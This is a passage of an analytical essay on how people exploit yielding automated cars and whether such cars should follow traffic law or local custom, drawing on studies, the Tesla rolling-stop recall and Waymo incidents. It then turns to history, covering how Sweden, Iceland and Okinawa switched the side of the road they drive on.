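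The longer gaps didn't reduce the number of rear-end conflicts, probably because most of them happened when a driver closed in quickly on a slower vehicle near a ramp, not during steady following.

### Pulling out in front of a cautious car

In the game of chicken, going straight is risky only because the other driver might do the same. If the other car always gives way, going straight earns b every time and swerving earns b − c. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) attributes this argument to Adam Millard-Ball, who predicted that people would widely exploit automated cars that always yield. Such cars remove the risk of going straight for everyone outside them, as automatic steering did for the driver inside.

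Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested whether people drive differently around a car they believe is automated. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, they describe how eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet road in the Netherlands and repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius with the same professional driver. In some runs the Prius looked ordinary, and in others it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and its driver held the wheel low down, out of sight. The driver aimed for the same speeds in both versions, so any difference in how the men responded should have come from what they believed about the car.

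As the Prius approached, each participant waited in a parking area and lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to drive itself. After nine of them read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do, their average smallest acceptable gap fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Drivers who had read this also cut back in sooner after overtaking, 1.3 seconds ahead of the car instead of 1.7. A warning that the car might miss things made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could see someone inside who could take over.

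The sticker didn't affect how closely people followed the Prius. A driver behind the Prius has to brake to avoid a crash, whereas a driver who pulls out in front depends on the Prius to brake. People drove differently only when the Prius would have to avoid the crash, as one would expect if they were exploiting it. The car was the same throughout, and they had no different driving to imitate.

Still, lowering a hand is easier than pulling out in front of a moving car, and most of the participants worked in science or technology. Participants may also have trusted the car to react quickly, with no intention of taking advantage of it. Soni and colleagues write only of potential exploitation. They cite a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues, in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more willing to take a gap at a junction if the approaching car was automated.

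Other field tests did find that people changed how closely they followed automated cars, though not necessarily to exploit them. In one test, nine drivers kept shorter gaps behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, and felt more comfortable. In another, with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely, sceptics stayed further back, and the rest followed both kinds of car in the same way. People who expect a car to brake smoothly may just feel safe following it more closely.

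Evidence from everyday traffic is more limited. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained that their driverless taxis were too cautious and that other vehicles could easily cut them off. One said that the car "keeps letting others go". These are passengers' impressions, and they don't show whether human taxi drivers get cut off less. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models people who cut in because they know an automated car will yield. The model can estimate how this behaviour would affect traffic, but not how common it is, because the model assumes that it happens.

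Pedestrians and cyclists could exploit a yielding car in the same way. Soni and colleagues report no consensus among studies on whether these road users behave differently when they can recognise an automated vehicle. In one experiment with video animations, cyclists gave way to automated cars more often after reading negative information about them. Whether people exploit a car may therefore depend on its reputation as well as on how it drives.

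If people always went first and automated cars always waited, that would be a convention too, with a different action for each role. It would prevent crashes and standoffs, though passengers in automated cars would spend more time waiting. People would also have to recognise an automated car in time and leave it enough room to stop. A driver who mistook a human-driven car for an automated one could pull out in front of someone who wasn't going to yield.

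Drivers might also start using the smaller gaps with one another. In Soni and colleagues' test, they did not do so in the ordinary runs, even though these were randomly mixed with the "self-driving" runs. The robot-car drivers, however, were slower to adjust when their automatic steering was switched off. This may be because a driver can lengthen a gap alone, but taking turns needs two people. A driver who gives way gains nothing unless the other driver gives way next time.

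## Whether automated cars should follow the law or local custom

If people pull out in front of automated cars because the cars always give way, one remedy is to make the cars drive more like everyone else. But people often break traffic laws in small ways, so a car that copies local habits will sometimes break the law too. If the car keeps to the law instead, it will sometimes surprise people who expect the local habit. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that waits three full seconds at every stop sign, leaving other drivers to wonder why it isn't moving.

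Many drivers roll through stop signs on quiet streets, which is illegal. This habit isn't a convention, because it saves a driver time whatever others do, but a driver behind may still expect the car ahead to roll through.

Speeding is partly a way to fit in with traffic. Suppose the limit on a motorway is 100 km/h, traffic moves at 110, and the next lane holds 15 cars per kilometre. About 150 cars an hour will overtake a car that keeps to the limit. A car that matches the traffic avoids most of this overtaking, but it has 21% more kinetic energy to lose if it crashes.

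Traffic law often gives drivers little guidance at a merge. Wang and colleagues point out that in congested traffic it forbids collisions but doesn't describe how drivers should make room for one another. In some places drivers take turns, and in others the joining driver waits or pushes in. An automated car has to follow some custom to merge, and following the local one needn't break any law.

### The argument from predictability

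The argument for following custom even against the law goes like this:

1. A car is safer when other people can predict what it will do.
2. People predict a car's behaviour from what local drivers usually do.
3. So an automated car should do what local drivers usually do.

Researchers tend to accept that automated cars should take local custom into account, but stop short of saying they should break the law to follow it. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' social expectations, which come from both formal and informal rules. But its proposed design includes a separate safety check that can overrule a socially acceptable manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that automated cars should break traffic regulations.

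The first premise is only partly true. Predictability helps when someone is there to anticipate what the driver will do, but it doesn't make a dangerous act safe. Running the same red light every morning is dangerous even if the neighbours have learned to expect it.

The second premise holds for cars that people take to be human-driven. When Soni and colleagues put a "Self-driving" sticker on an ordinary Prius, other drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of it. This suggests that people can form separate expectations of a car they recognise as automated.

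Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because copying a habit is only one way to be predictable. A car that brakes early and gently for a stop sign, for example, gives the driver behind plenty of warning.

Some customs are also dangerous. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. One said that the cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. The same expert thought a car should match the speed of traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be riskier. These views are consistent if the aim is to reduce risk and custom matters only because it affects that risk.

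Customs also differ from place to place. Another of the experts observed that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings, although both want to avoid hurting anyone. Which side of the road to drive on is an easy case, because law and custom agree and maps record it. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, brought its cars to Tokyo in 2025, local taxi drivers first drove them by hand to map the streets. But a map of the lanes doesn't show who usually gives way where two lanes merge. Ten experts whom Dong and colleagues consulted listed inflexibility about local norms among the main shortcomings of current automated cars.

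Finally, a fleet could entrench a bad habit. Thousands of cars running the same software are a committed minority, and some drivers seem to copy the short gaps they see automated vehicles leave. A fleet that rolled through stop signs might make rolling more common, and would keep doing it after people had begun to stop properly.

But a fleet that obeys the law also influences other drivers, and it can limit their speed even if none of them choose to copy it. On a road where nobody can overtake, a car driving at the speed limit keeps everyone behind it from going faster. If one car in ten drives this way, a random line of 20 cars has an 88% chance of including at least one. This would slow traffic down, though it could irritate a lot of people.

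### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla tried following custom at stop signs by giving some of its cars a "rolling stop" function, part of a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Beta). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, gives the details.

The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if the driver had switched it on, the car was already below that speed and had a clear enough view, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

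Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described the function as a defect related to motor vehicle safety.

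The argument from predictability gives the rolling-stop function almost no support. The cars were designed to roll through only when they detected nobody whose path they might cross, so they would surprise hardly anyone. They stopped fully when other people were around, which is when a mismatch with local habit could matter. A driver close behind might be the one exception, since the recall report doesn't explain which moving cars counted as relevant. Otherwise, the function's only benefits were a smoother ride and a few seconds saved.

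However, the sensors might miss someone. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres every second, and a full stop gives it more time to detect a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The lack of known crashes is mildly reassuring, but the report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made, so nobody can calculate a crash rate.

The recall also shows that the law treats drivers and manufacturers differently. A person who rolls through a stop sign once may get a ticket. Tesla had written the offence into its software, so every car with the function switched on could repeat it. NHTSA could act without waiting for a crash, because failing to stop may increase the risk of one. A year later it pressed Tesla into a much larger recall of 362,758 cars, even though many people drive the same way. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons, along with driving straight on from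 turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness, but by mid-2025 people in San Francisco had noticed a change. SFist (2025) reported that the cars had begun to creep forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described one that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn.

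Waymo confirmed that it had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, the company also says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

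Some people found them less predictable. A pedestrian told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. He had preferred the cars when they kept strictly to the law. Another resident saw two Waymos break with local custom by changing lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so, though their driving may have resembled a New York taxi driver's.

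These are anecdotes, and they don't all show a deliberate policy. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular violations, and the U-turn may have been a mistake. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, but the company says it designs its cars to stop completely.

Crash records give a better, though indirect, measure of how often automated cars surprise people. A driver who doesn't expect the car ahead to stop may run into the back of it. If law-abiding driving often surprised other drivers, they should hit Waymos from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars from behind.

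*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four US cities. During the years studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated vehicles (regulators raised the threshold in June 2025), while people often don't report minor crashes. So the researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the figure for injuries.

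| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Waymo hits another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 40% lower |

Other drivers hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit one another, which counts against the idea that the cars' caution was a serious danger. The reduction is smaller than for crashes overall, though. Waymos are hit from behind at 60% of the human rate, but their overall crash rate is 32% of the human rate, so being hit from behind makes up about 1.9 times as large a share of their crashes as of human drivers'. One would expect a larger share even if Waymos didn't surprise the drivers behind them, because a careful car can prevent its own mistakes more easily than those of other drivers, though critics could take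 it as a sign of surprise. The data can't show whether Waymos would have been hit from behind even less often if they had followed local habits more closely.

The data also end in December 2024, before the reports of assertive driving, and don't cover freeways. Comparing how often other drivers hit Waymos from behind before and after the change would be more informative. Waymo's figures are too broad for this. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. The cars don't seem to have become much more dangerous, but serious crashes are rare and are a poor measure of everyday surprises.

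Axios reports that, among the three cities with enough data, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest in San Francisco, where its cars crashed 35% less often, compared with 76% less often in Phoenix. This gap would fit Ludwick's view that passive cars have trouble in a crowded city, but many other differences between the two cities could also explain it.

### The argument for keeping the law

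Another argument for having automated cars follow the law is predictability. A visitor can look up the law, but local habits are harder to learn and rarely universal. If 60% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 40% stop, nobody can be sure what the next driver will do. A fleet that always stops would be more predictable than the people around it, if they could recognise its cars. They would then expect one thing from human drivers and another from automated cars, much as a convention can assign different actions to different roles.

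It also matters who decides which laws automated cars may break. A company that makes this choice sets traffic policy for everyone on the road, and it earns more when its cars complete more trips. A legislature can weigh the interests of pedestrians and cyclists who never ride in those cars.

This argument works better for robotaxis than for privately owned cars. A Waymo has conspicuous sensors, but a Tesla looks the same whether its owner or its software is driving. Someone following the Tesla can't tell whether to expect it to drive like a person or like software.

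A more serious difficulty is that traffic laws can conflict. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck parked on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers shouldn't cross the line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either. People go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Suryana and colleagues put a similar case to their 18 experts. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. Only one expert, who was also the only one with a background in the legal side of automated vehicles, explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because following closely could distress the cyclist and holding up traffic could lead drivers behind to take risks.

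The researchers asked the experts what would happen, and many never said what should happen, so their answers weren't a vote. The researchers also told them that the lane was empty at that moment, whereas a real car would have to judge whether it would stay empty. Still, most of the experts who gave an opinion treated the law as something to follow unless it got in the way of safety or other practical aims, and none of them treated safety as optional.

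What the law requires can also depend on custom. The California Highway Patrol holds back freeway traffic with a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. Drivers are legally required to obey the police, but they can't do so unless they recognise that the zigzag is an order.

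In autumn 2026 a Waymo tried to drive past a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and three others entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets and recalled its cars' software over problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

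To handle the traffic break, the cars needed to know what people mean by a particular signal. That meaning is a convention, and one that supports the law. Making the cars more assertive wouldn't have fixed the problem, and neither would making them stricter about posted rules, because the police were suspending those rules.

So automated cars have the most reason to follow custom where the law gives no rule, as at many merges, or where people need custom to understand a legal instruction. They have the least reason when it only saves time, as with a rolling stop on an empty street. Cases like the cyclist are harder, because following the law may create some risk and nobody has measured how much.

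### What regulators ask for

Suryana and colleagues describe guidelines from the UN body that develops international vehicle rules. The guidelines compare automated cars with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver rather than an average one. The tests cover emergencies, such as a vehicle cutting in or the car ahead braking hard. A car that does better than the model counts as safer than such a driver. But everyone benefits when a car avoids a crash, so these tests don't settle whether an automated car may cross a line to pass a cyclist.

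Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, requiring safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It also requires the cars to drive legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This definition allows for occasional violations, but the Act has no provision excusing a violation because local drivers commit it routinely.

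California has focused on who is responsible for a violation. The San Bruno police who stopped the Waymo for its U-turn couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* describes a law, due to take effect in July 2026, that makes operating companies directly liable for their cars' traffic violations. A company would then have to weigh the time it saves by following a custom against the penalties for breaking the law.

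Legislators can remove some of these conflicts by writing sensible exceptions into the law. One expert in Suryana and colleagues' study expected the car to overtake the cyclist legally, because British law allows this when the cyclist is travelling at less than 10 mph.

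## How countries changed the side of the road

Drivers almost everywhere now keep to the side of the road that the law requires. For a long time there was only custom, and some of the first laws confirmed what drivers already did. A Danish envoy noticed in 1709 that Russians passed one another on the right, but Empress Elizabeth didn't make it the rule until 1752.

Dozens of countries have changed sides since then. These changes are the best historical evidence on how a whole population can move from one convention to another when a mismatch can be fatal. But only a few are well documented, and the accident figures are weaker evidence than popular accounts suggest.

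### How Europe settled on its sides

Young uses European driving to illustrate how a convention can build up from precedents. In the adaptive-play model, a coachman who has recently met mostly carriages keeping left also keeps left, which sets a precedent for the next coachman. Nobody has to choose a side for the whole country, and different regions can end up on different sides.

The side a country chose may not have been pure chance. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin, a US highway official who was in Stockholm for the change, calls the origins "clouded in antiquity" but links the choice to where the driver sat. Drivers on a coach seat kept left, while postilions, who steered the team from the back of one of the horses, kept right. A postilion usually rode the left rear horse, to keep the whip hand free, and could judge the gap better if oncoming wagons passed on the left.

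According to a popular story, Napoleon moved France and its conquests to the right, but historians who looked for documents to support it have found none. Twelve years after Napoleon's rule ended, the English writer Edward Planta reported that Paris coachmen had no rule and jostled past one another. This is the third equilibrium of the driving game, in which everyone picks a side at random. Young imagines the inconvenience if drivers had to get out and negotiate whenever two vehicles met. Parisians evidently managed without negotiating, probably because carriages in a crowded street moved slowly enough that a wrong guess caused only a brief delay. Rotterdam had no fixed rule until 1917, when the police made everyone keep right.

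### Countries with two rules

In 1901 Italy let each province write its own traffic code, including which side of the road to drive on. Brescia and Vicenza kept right, but Verona, which lies between them, kept left, so a driver crossing all three had to change sides twice. Milan, Turin and Florence also kept left. Some Italians thought driving on the left was safer in cities, because pedestrians were used to keeping right and could see the vehicles coming towards them. In 1923 Mussolini decreed that the left-hand areas would gradually switch to driving on the right.

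Spain switched to driving on the right in 1918, but Madrid drove on the left until 1924. In Austria the change took 17 years and moved roughly from west to east. Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, switched in 1921, and North Tyrol followed in 1930. East Tyrol and Carinthia switched in 1935, and the remaining provinces in 1938, the year Germany annexed the country.

In Canada, Quebec and Ontario had always kept right. British Columbia changed from left to right in stages between 1920 and 1923, New Brunswick in 1922, Nova Scotia in 1923 and Prince Edward Island in 1924. Newfoundland, not yet part of Canada, changed in 1947. Baldwin gives 1922 as the year Canada changed, but that date fits only New Brunswick.

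Provinces of the same country could keep different rules because most journeys were short. Few carts left their own province, so drivers seldom met anyone with the other habit, even if the country was evenly divided. Cars and long-distance travel made the differences dangerous, because more drivers entered provinces where people kept to the other side.

In 1919, 104 countries and territories drove on the left and 104 on the right. Between then and 1986, 34 switched from left to right. Governments made the switch in the Austrian sequence, so it doesn't show that drivers near the border began copying the people across it. The sequence still resembles models in which a convention spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

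### Why Sweden changed against the voters' wishes

Sweden required traffic to keep left from 1734. By the 1950s it was the only country in mainland Europe that still did, and its parliament had been considering bills to change sides since the 1920s. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9% voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to move to the right, according to The Generalist Academy's *Switching sides* (2020). Only about half of the electorate took part, so about two fifths of eligible voters voted to stay on the left.

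Cross-border traffic was one reason for Sweden to change. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and planners expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Baldwin reports that accidents involving Swedish drivers abroad, and foreign drivers in Sweden, were increasing faster than the number of crossings. The authorities assumed the difference in rules caused this.

Another reason was that most cars in Sweden had the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right, because Swedes imported them from neighbouring countries or bought models built for export. On a left-hand road, the driver sat next to the kerb and had to move most of the car into the oncoming lane to see whether it was safe to overtake.

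Keeping right was therefore the better convention for Swedish cars, but no driver could adopt it alone. When a mismatch means a head-on crash, the tipping share stays close to one half even if the new convention is clearly better, so about half of Sweden's drivers would have had to change sides at once for the change to spread on its own. In May 1963, parliament voted by almost six to one to make everyone change on a single day in 1967.

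Delay had already raised the cost of Sweden's change. Officials estimated it at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. The final estimate was over 600 million, or about $120 million at the time. Inflation explains some of the increase, but Sweden also had far more cars, buses and junctions to convert.

### Four years of preparation

The government set up a commission of six people, with separate advisers on safety and on technical and economic questions. Its staff had to install the equipment for right-hand traffic while everybody still drove on the left.

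They replaced or added about 220,000 signs, by Baldwin's count. (The often-cited figure of 350,000 comes from a report published in 1966, a year before the change.) Many signs went up early as duplicates on the right-hand side, which helped drivers get used to them. Crews covered duplicates that would have been misleading, such as directional arrows, until the day of the change.

Crews couldn't leave all the new road markings until the last night. Sweden's existing lines were yellow, so they painted the new ones white, and drivers were to obey the yellow lines until the change and the white lines afterwards. Crews also painted some arrows without heads and added the heads on the day of the change.

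The commission's researchers found that letting drivers practise in advance could do harm. In simulations, people who drove on the left, then the right, then the left again made more mistakes than people who stayed on the left throughout. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad and come home showed the same problem. The commission therefore advised against early practice and concentrated its teaching in the weeks around the change. It chose early September partly because schools would have just reopened.

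Another simulation suggested that old habits are tied to familiar places. Drivers who moved to a new environment when the change happened made fewer errors than those who stayed where they were. But when they returned to familiar surroundings, they made more errors than those who had never left.

Pedestrians were harder to prepare. When researchers filmed people stepping off the kerb, 70% looked right first, which was correct for left-hand traffic, and 15% looked left. Most people looked left only once they were about two metres into the road. After the change, cars in the nearest lane would come from the left.

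Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, available in nine languages. The campaign's H, for *höger* (right), appeared on milk cartons and underwear. A song called "Keep to the Right, Svensson" reached number five in the charts, according to Popular Science. 99% Invisible explains that the title is a pun, because keeping to the right in Swedish also means being faithful to one's spouse.

### Ten minutes on a Sunday morning

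In most of the country, the change on 3 September 1967 went like this:

1. At 01:00, a ban on all non-essential traffic began.
2. Crews uncovered the new signs and removed or covered the old ones.
3. At 04:50, the few vehicles still on the road stopped, moved carefully to the right-hand side, and stopped again.
4. At 05:00, they drove on.
5. At 06:00, the ban ended and everyone else could drive.

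The ban lasted longer in the big cities, up to 28 hours in Stockholm, because crews had to rebuild junctions and couldn't remove the tram platforms until the trams stopped running.

Stopping traffic mattered more than the hour chosen for the change. If drivers had switched gradually, at some point half would have been keeping left and half keeping right, and half of all meetings would have been between drivers following different rules. Because traffic was stopped, drivers passed that point while no two cars were moving towards each other.

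The priority rule at junctions changed on the same day. Drivers had yielded to vehicles on their left, and now had to yield to vehicles on their right. A driver who remembered the new side of the road but forgot the new priority could still cause a crash.

Habits took longer to change. In a survey for the commission, the average driver reported slipping back to the left at least once. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days to remind pedestrians which way to look. In late October, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the change. One Swedish psychologist predicted that some people would still have left-hand reflexes until 2020.

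The public came to support the change faster. Nearly two months after it, 57% of people in an opinion poll were in favour and 20% were opposed. Baldwin wonders whether this was only acceptance of the inevitable. The result is also what one would expect of a convention, since almost nobody wants to drive on the left once everyone else keeps right.

### Buses, trams and the bill

Just over half the money went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles. About 40% went on roads and traffic controls, and about 5% on information and training. The government recovered nearly all the money through a special vehicle tax between 1964 and 1967. Car owners paid directly only for new headlamps, which they needed because the old ones threw their light towards the wrong side.

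Buses were the biggest problem because their doors opened on the left, which now faced the middle of the road. This table shows the fleet on the day of the change, using Baldwin's figures.

| Type of bus | Number |
|---|---|
| Old, with new doors only | 2,900 |
| Old, completely rebuilt | 630 |
| Old, with doors already on both sides | 150 |
| New, for right-hand traffic only | 2,520 |
| New, with doors on both sides | 1,500 |
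| Total | 7,700 |

The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* reports instead that Sweden bought over 1,000 new buses and fitted 8,000 older ones with doors on both sides. The figure of 8,000 can't be right if the whole fleet was 7,700. Baldwin mentions about 1,000 buses that operators retired early, and another 1,000 or so that they needed for other reasons, including the closure of tram lines. Either group may be the source of the claim about new buses.

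Most of the trams in Stockholm and Malmö disappeared, as did those in Helsingborg. Stockholm had decided much earlier to replace most of its trams with a metro, so changing sides doesn't explain all of these losses. The city also used the change to install better signs, create more one-way streets and ban daytime parking in most of the centre. Baldwin suspected the parking rules were "riding on the coattails" of the larger programme. He thought it might be impossible to isolate the effect of driving on the right in Stockholm because so many things changed at once.

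### What happened to accidents in Sweden

In the first two months after the change, the accident rate matched neither of two expert forecasts. Some experts had expected a high rate that would slowly decline, and others a moderate rate that would rise as people relaxed, then fall back to average.

| Period | Record after the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First day (Sunday) | 157 accidents, 32 with injuries, no deaths | No figure for an ordinary Sunday |
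| First Monday | 125 accidents, none fatal | 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays |
| First two months | Accidents about average, fatal ones far fewer | Usual rate for the season |
| First weeks | Motor insurance claims down 40% | Back to normal over the next six weeks |
| All of 1967 | 1,077 deaths | 1,313 in 1965 |

The first day's total of 157 is well within the range for earlier Mondays, though Popular Science describes it as far below a typical day's. The roads had also been closed for part of that Sunday. The absence of deaths is more unusual. Sweden had about three and a half road deaths a day in 1965, and if they happened independently, only about 3% of days would have had none. Still, this was a single day, with a traffic ban and heavy policing.

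The Monday count is a better comparison because most people could drive normally by then. It was only slightly below the lowest count from the earlier Mondays, so it is good evidence that there was no catastrophe, but only weak evidence of an improvement.

The 40% fall in insurance claims appears in many retellings, including the Adam Smith Institute's, generally without a reference to the insurers' own records, so it needs a better source. The figure and Baldwin's report that total accidents were about average can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If claims fell by 40% and then recovered steadily over six weeks, they would have been only about 14% below normal across the two months, which someone counting accidents reported to the police might well call average.

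The annual deaths are the most misleading numbers in the table. Popular Science dates the 1,313 deaths to 1965, while Viewpoint Vancouver (2018) gives the same number as the end of a rise from 1950 to 1966. Either one source has the wrong year, or the total was the same in both years. More importantly, Swedes drove on the left for two thirds of 1967. At the 1965 rate, about 881 people would have died by 2 September, leaving 196 deaths for the rest of the year. That would mean deaths fell by 55% after the change, which seems too much. Deaths had probably already fallen before the change, perhaps partly because new rules from January made pedestrians obey signals and drivers yield to people crossing on a green light.

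The most informative result is Baldwin's finding that the number of accidents was average but far fewer were fatal. Traffic was only very slightly lighter than usual, too little to explain the drop in fatal accidents. People seem to have crashed about as often as usual but less violently, as one would expect if they were driving more slowly. Cyclists and moped riders were an exception, with more injury accidents than usual in the first few weeks.

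### Caution, speed limits and steering wheels

The government lowered speed limits on the day of the change, which can explain part of the fall in deaths. In towns the limit went from 50 to 40 km/h, and a car at 40 has 36% less kinetic energy than one at 50. On ordinary roads outside towns the limit was 60 km/h for two days and then 70.

Drivers were also more careful than the limits required. An eyewitness quoted by the Adam Smith Institute saw cars crawling at 15 mph (24 km/h) with their headlights on. Christina Rudin-Brown, a specialist in how drivers adapt to change, told Popular Science that everyone was half expecting everyone else to make a mistake. When people are ready for a driver to turn into the wrong lane, each mismatch does less harm, even if mismatches become more common.

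The usual explanation for the good start is that people thought the roads had become more dangerous than they were, drove more carefully, and relaxed as the danger failed to appear. The timing of the insurance claims gives this some support. Claims were apparently back to normal by about mid-October, while the authorities were still raising some speed limits, or leaving the decision to local officials, later that month. If the speed limits alone had kept claims down, claims should have stayed low for longer.

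Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) has a simple formula for such cases. Let E be the change in safety that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, and A the change that actually happens. Then

A = (1 + f)E,

where f measures how people respond. If f is zero, people carry on as before. If it is −1, their response cancels the expected effect, and below −1 it reverses it. Suppose that engineers expected a change of sides to make roads 10% less safe, but they became 20% safer. Then f would be −3. The book puts the Swedish and Icelandic changes in this last group because deaths fell substantially after both. It also warns against calling the response "risk compensation", since that name assumes a cause that the figures alone don't establish.

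The calculation depends on E being negative, which is doubtful for Sweden. Old reflexes made the roads more dangerous for a while, but drivers now sat near the middle of the road instead of by the kerb, so they could see better when overtaking. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, tried to measure this lasting benefit. After 1967, Sweden and many other European countries drove on the right in left-hand-drive cars. Roesel found a weighted combination of those other countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's in that period, then compared it with Sweden before 1967, when, of these countries, only Sweden had drivers sitting on the kerb side.

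By this comparison, driving on the right reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%. If Swedes had driven on the right from 1953 to 1966, over 4,000 fewer people would have died on the roads, or nearly 300 a year. Roesel later described the result to Popular Science as a "one-third markup in risk" for cars with the wheel on the wrong side. The two figures differ slightly, because removing a one-third markup lowers risk by 25%, not 30%.

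The change could have had a lasting benefit even though Swedish accident rates were back to their earlier levels by 1969. The number of cars was growing quickly, so deaths could return to their old level and still be lower than they would have been without the change. Deaths per car kept falling, but they were falling anyway, so the evidence for a lasting benefit has to come from the comparison with other countries.

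That comparison can't easily separate the effect of switching sides from the effects of Sweden's other permanent changes in 1967, including rebuilt junctions, clearer signs and a stricter priority rule. Roesel thinks the switch itself is the likelier cause. The benefit also appeared in minor accidents, which fits an explanation based on what drivers could see. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but a lasting benefit from better sightlines and a temporary one from caution and low speeds together fit the evidence better than either does alone.

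### Iceland, Okinawa and Samoa

Three later changes help to separate these causes, because they did not all improve the driver's view.

| Place | Date | Change | Where most car drivers sat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3 September 1967 | Left to right | Towards the middle of the road |
| Iceland | 26 May 1968 | Left to right | Towards the middle of the road |
| Okinawa | 30 July 1978 | Right to left | Beside the kerb |
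| Samoa | 7 September 2009 | Right to left | Beside the kerb |

Iceland had planned to move to the right decades earlier, but British forces occupied the country during the Second World War, and their vehicles, which drove on the left, outnumbered civilian ones. When the change came, workers altered 1,662 signs in one night, and the only reported injury was a boy who broke his leg on a bicycle. Accident rates dropped briefly and then returned to their earlier trend, which suggests that drivers were more careful only for a while. The figures show no sign of a large lasting benefit, even though most Icelandic cars already had the steering wheel on the left, but Iceland was too small for them to rule one out.

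Okinawa drove on the left, like the rest of Japan, until American forces moved it to the right in 1945. Japan regained control in 1972, and an international convention required one side for the whole country, so Okinawa had to return to the left. For the switch, the authorities banned ordinary traffic for eight hours, brought in extra police from other parts of Japan, and moved the covers from the new signs to the old ones. The conversion cost about $150 million and included changes to 1,000 buses, 5,000 taxis and the headlights of 300,000 vehicles.

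The start was less smooth than Sweden's. Drivers turning at junctions often ended up on the right out of habit, which led to collisions. One bus overturned, and some accounts also mention two buses meeting head on. These reports of individual crashes are consistent with the poorer view from the kerb, but they can't show that accidents increased without a count from an ordinary week for comparison.

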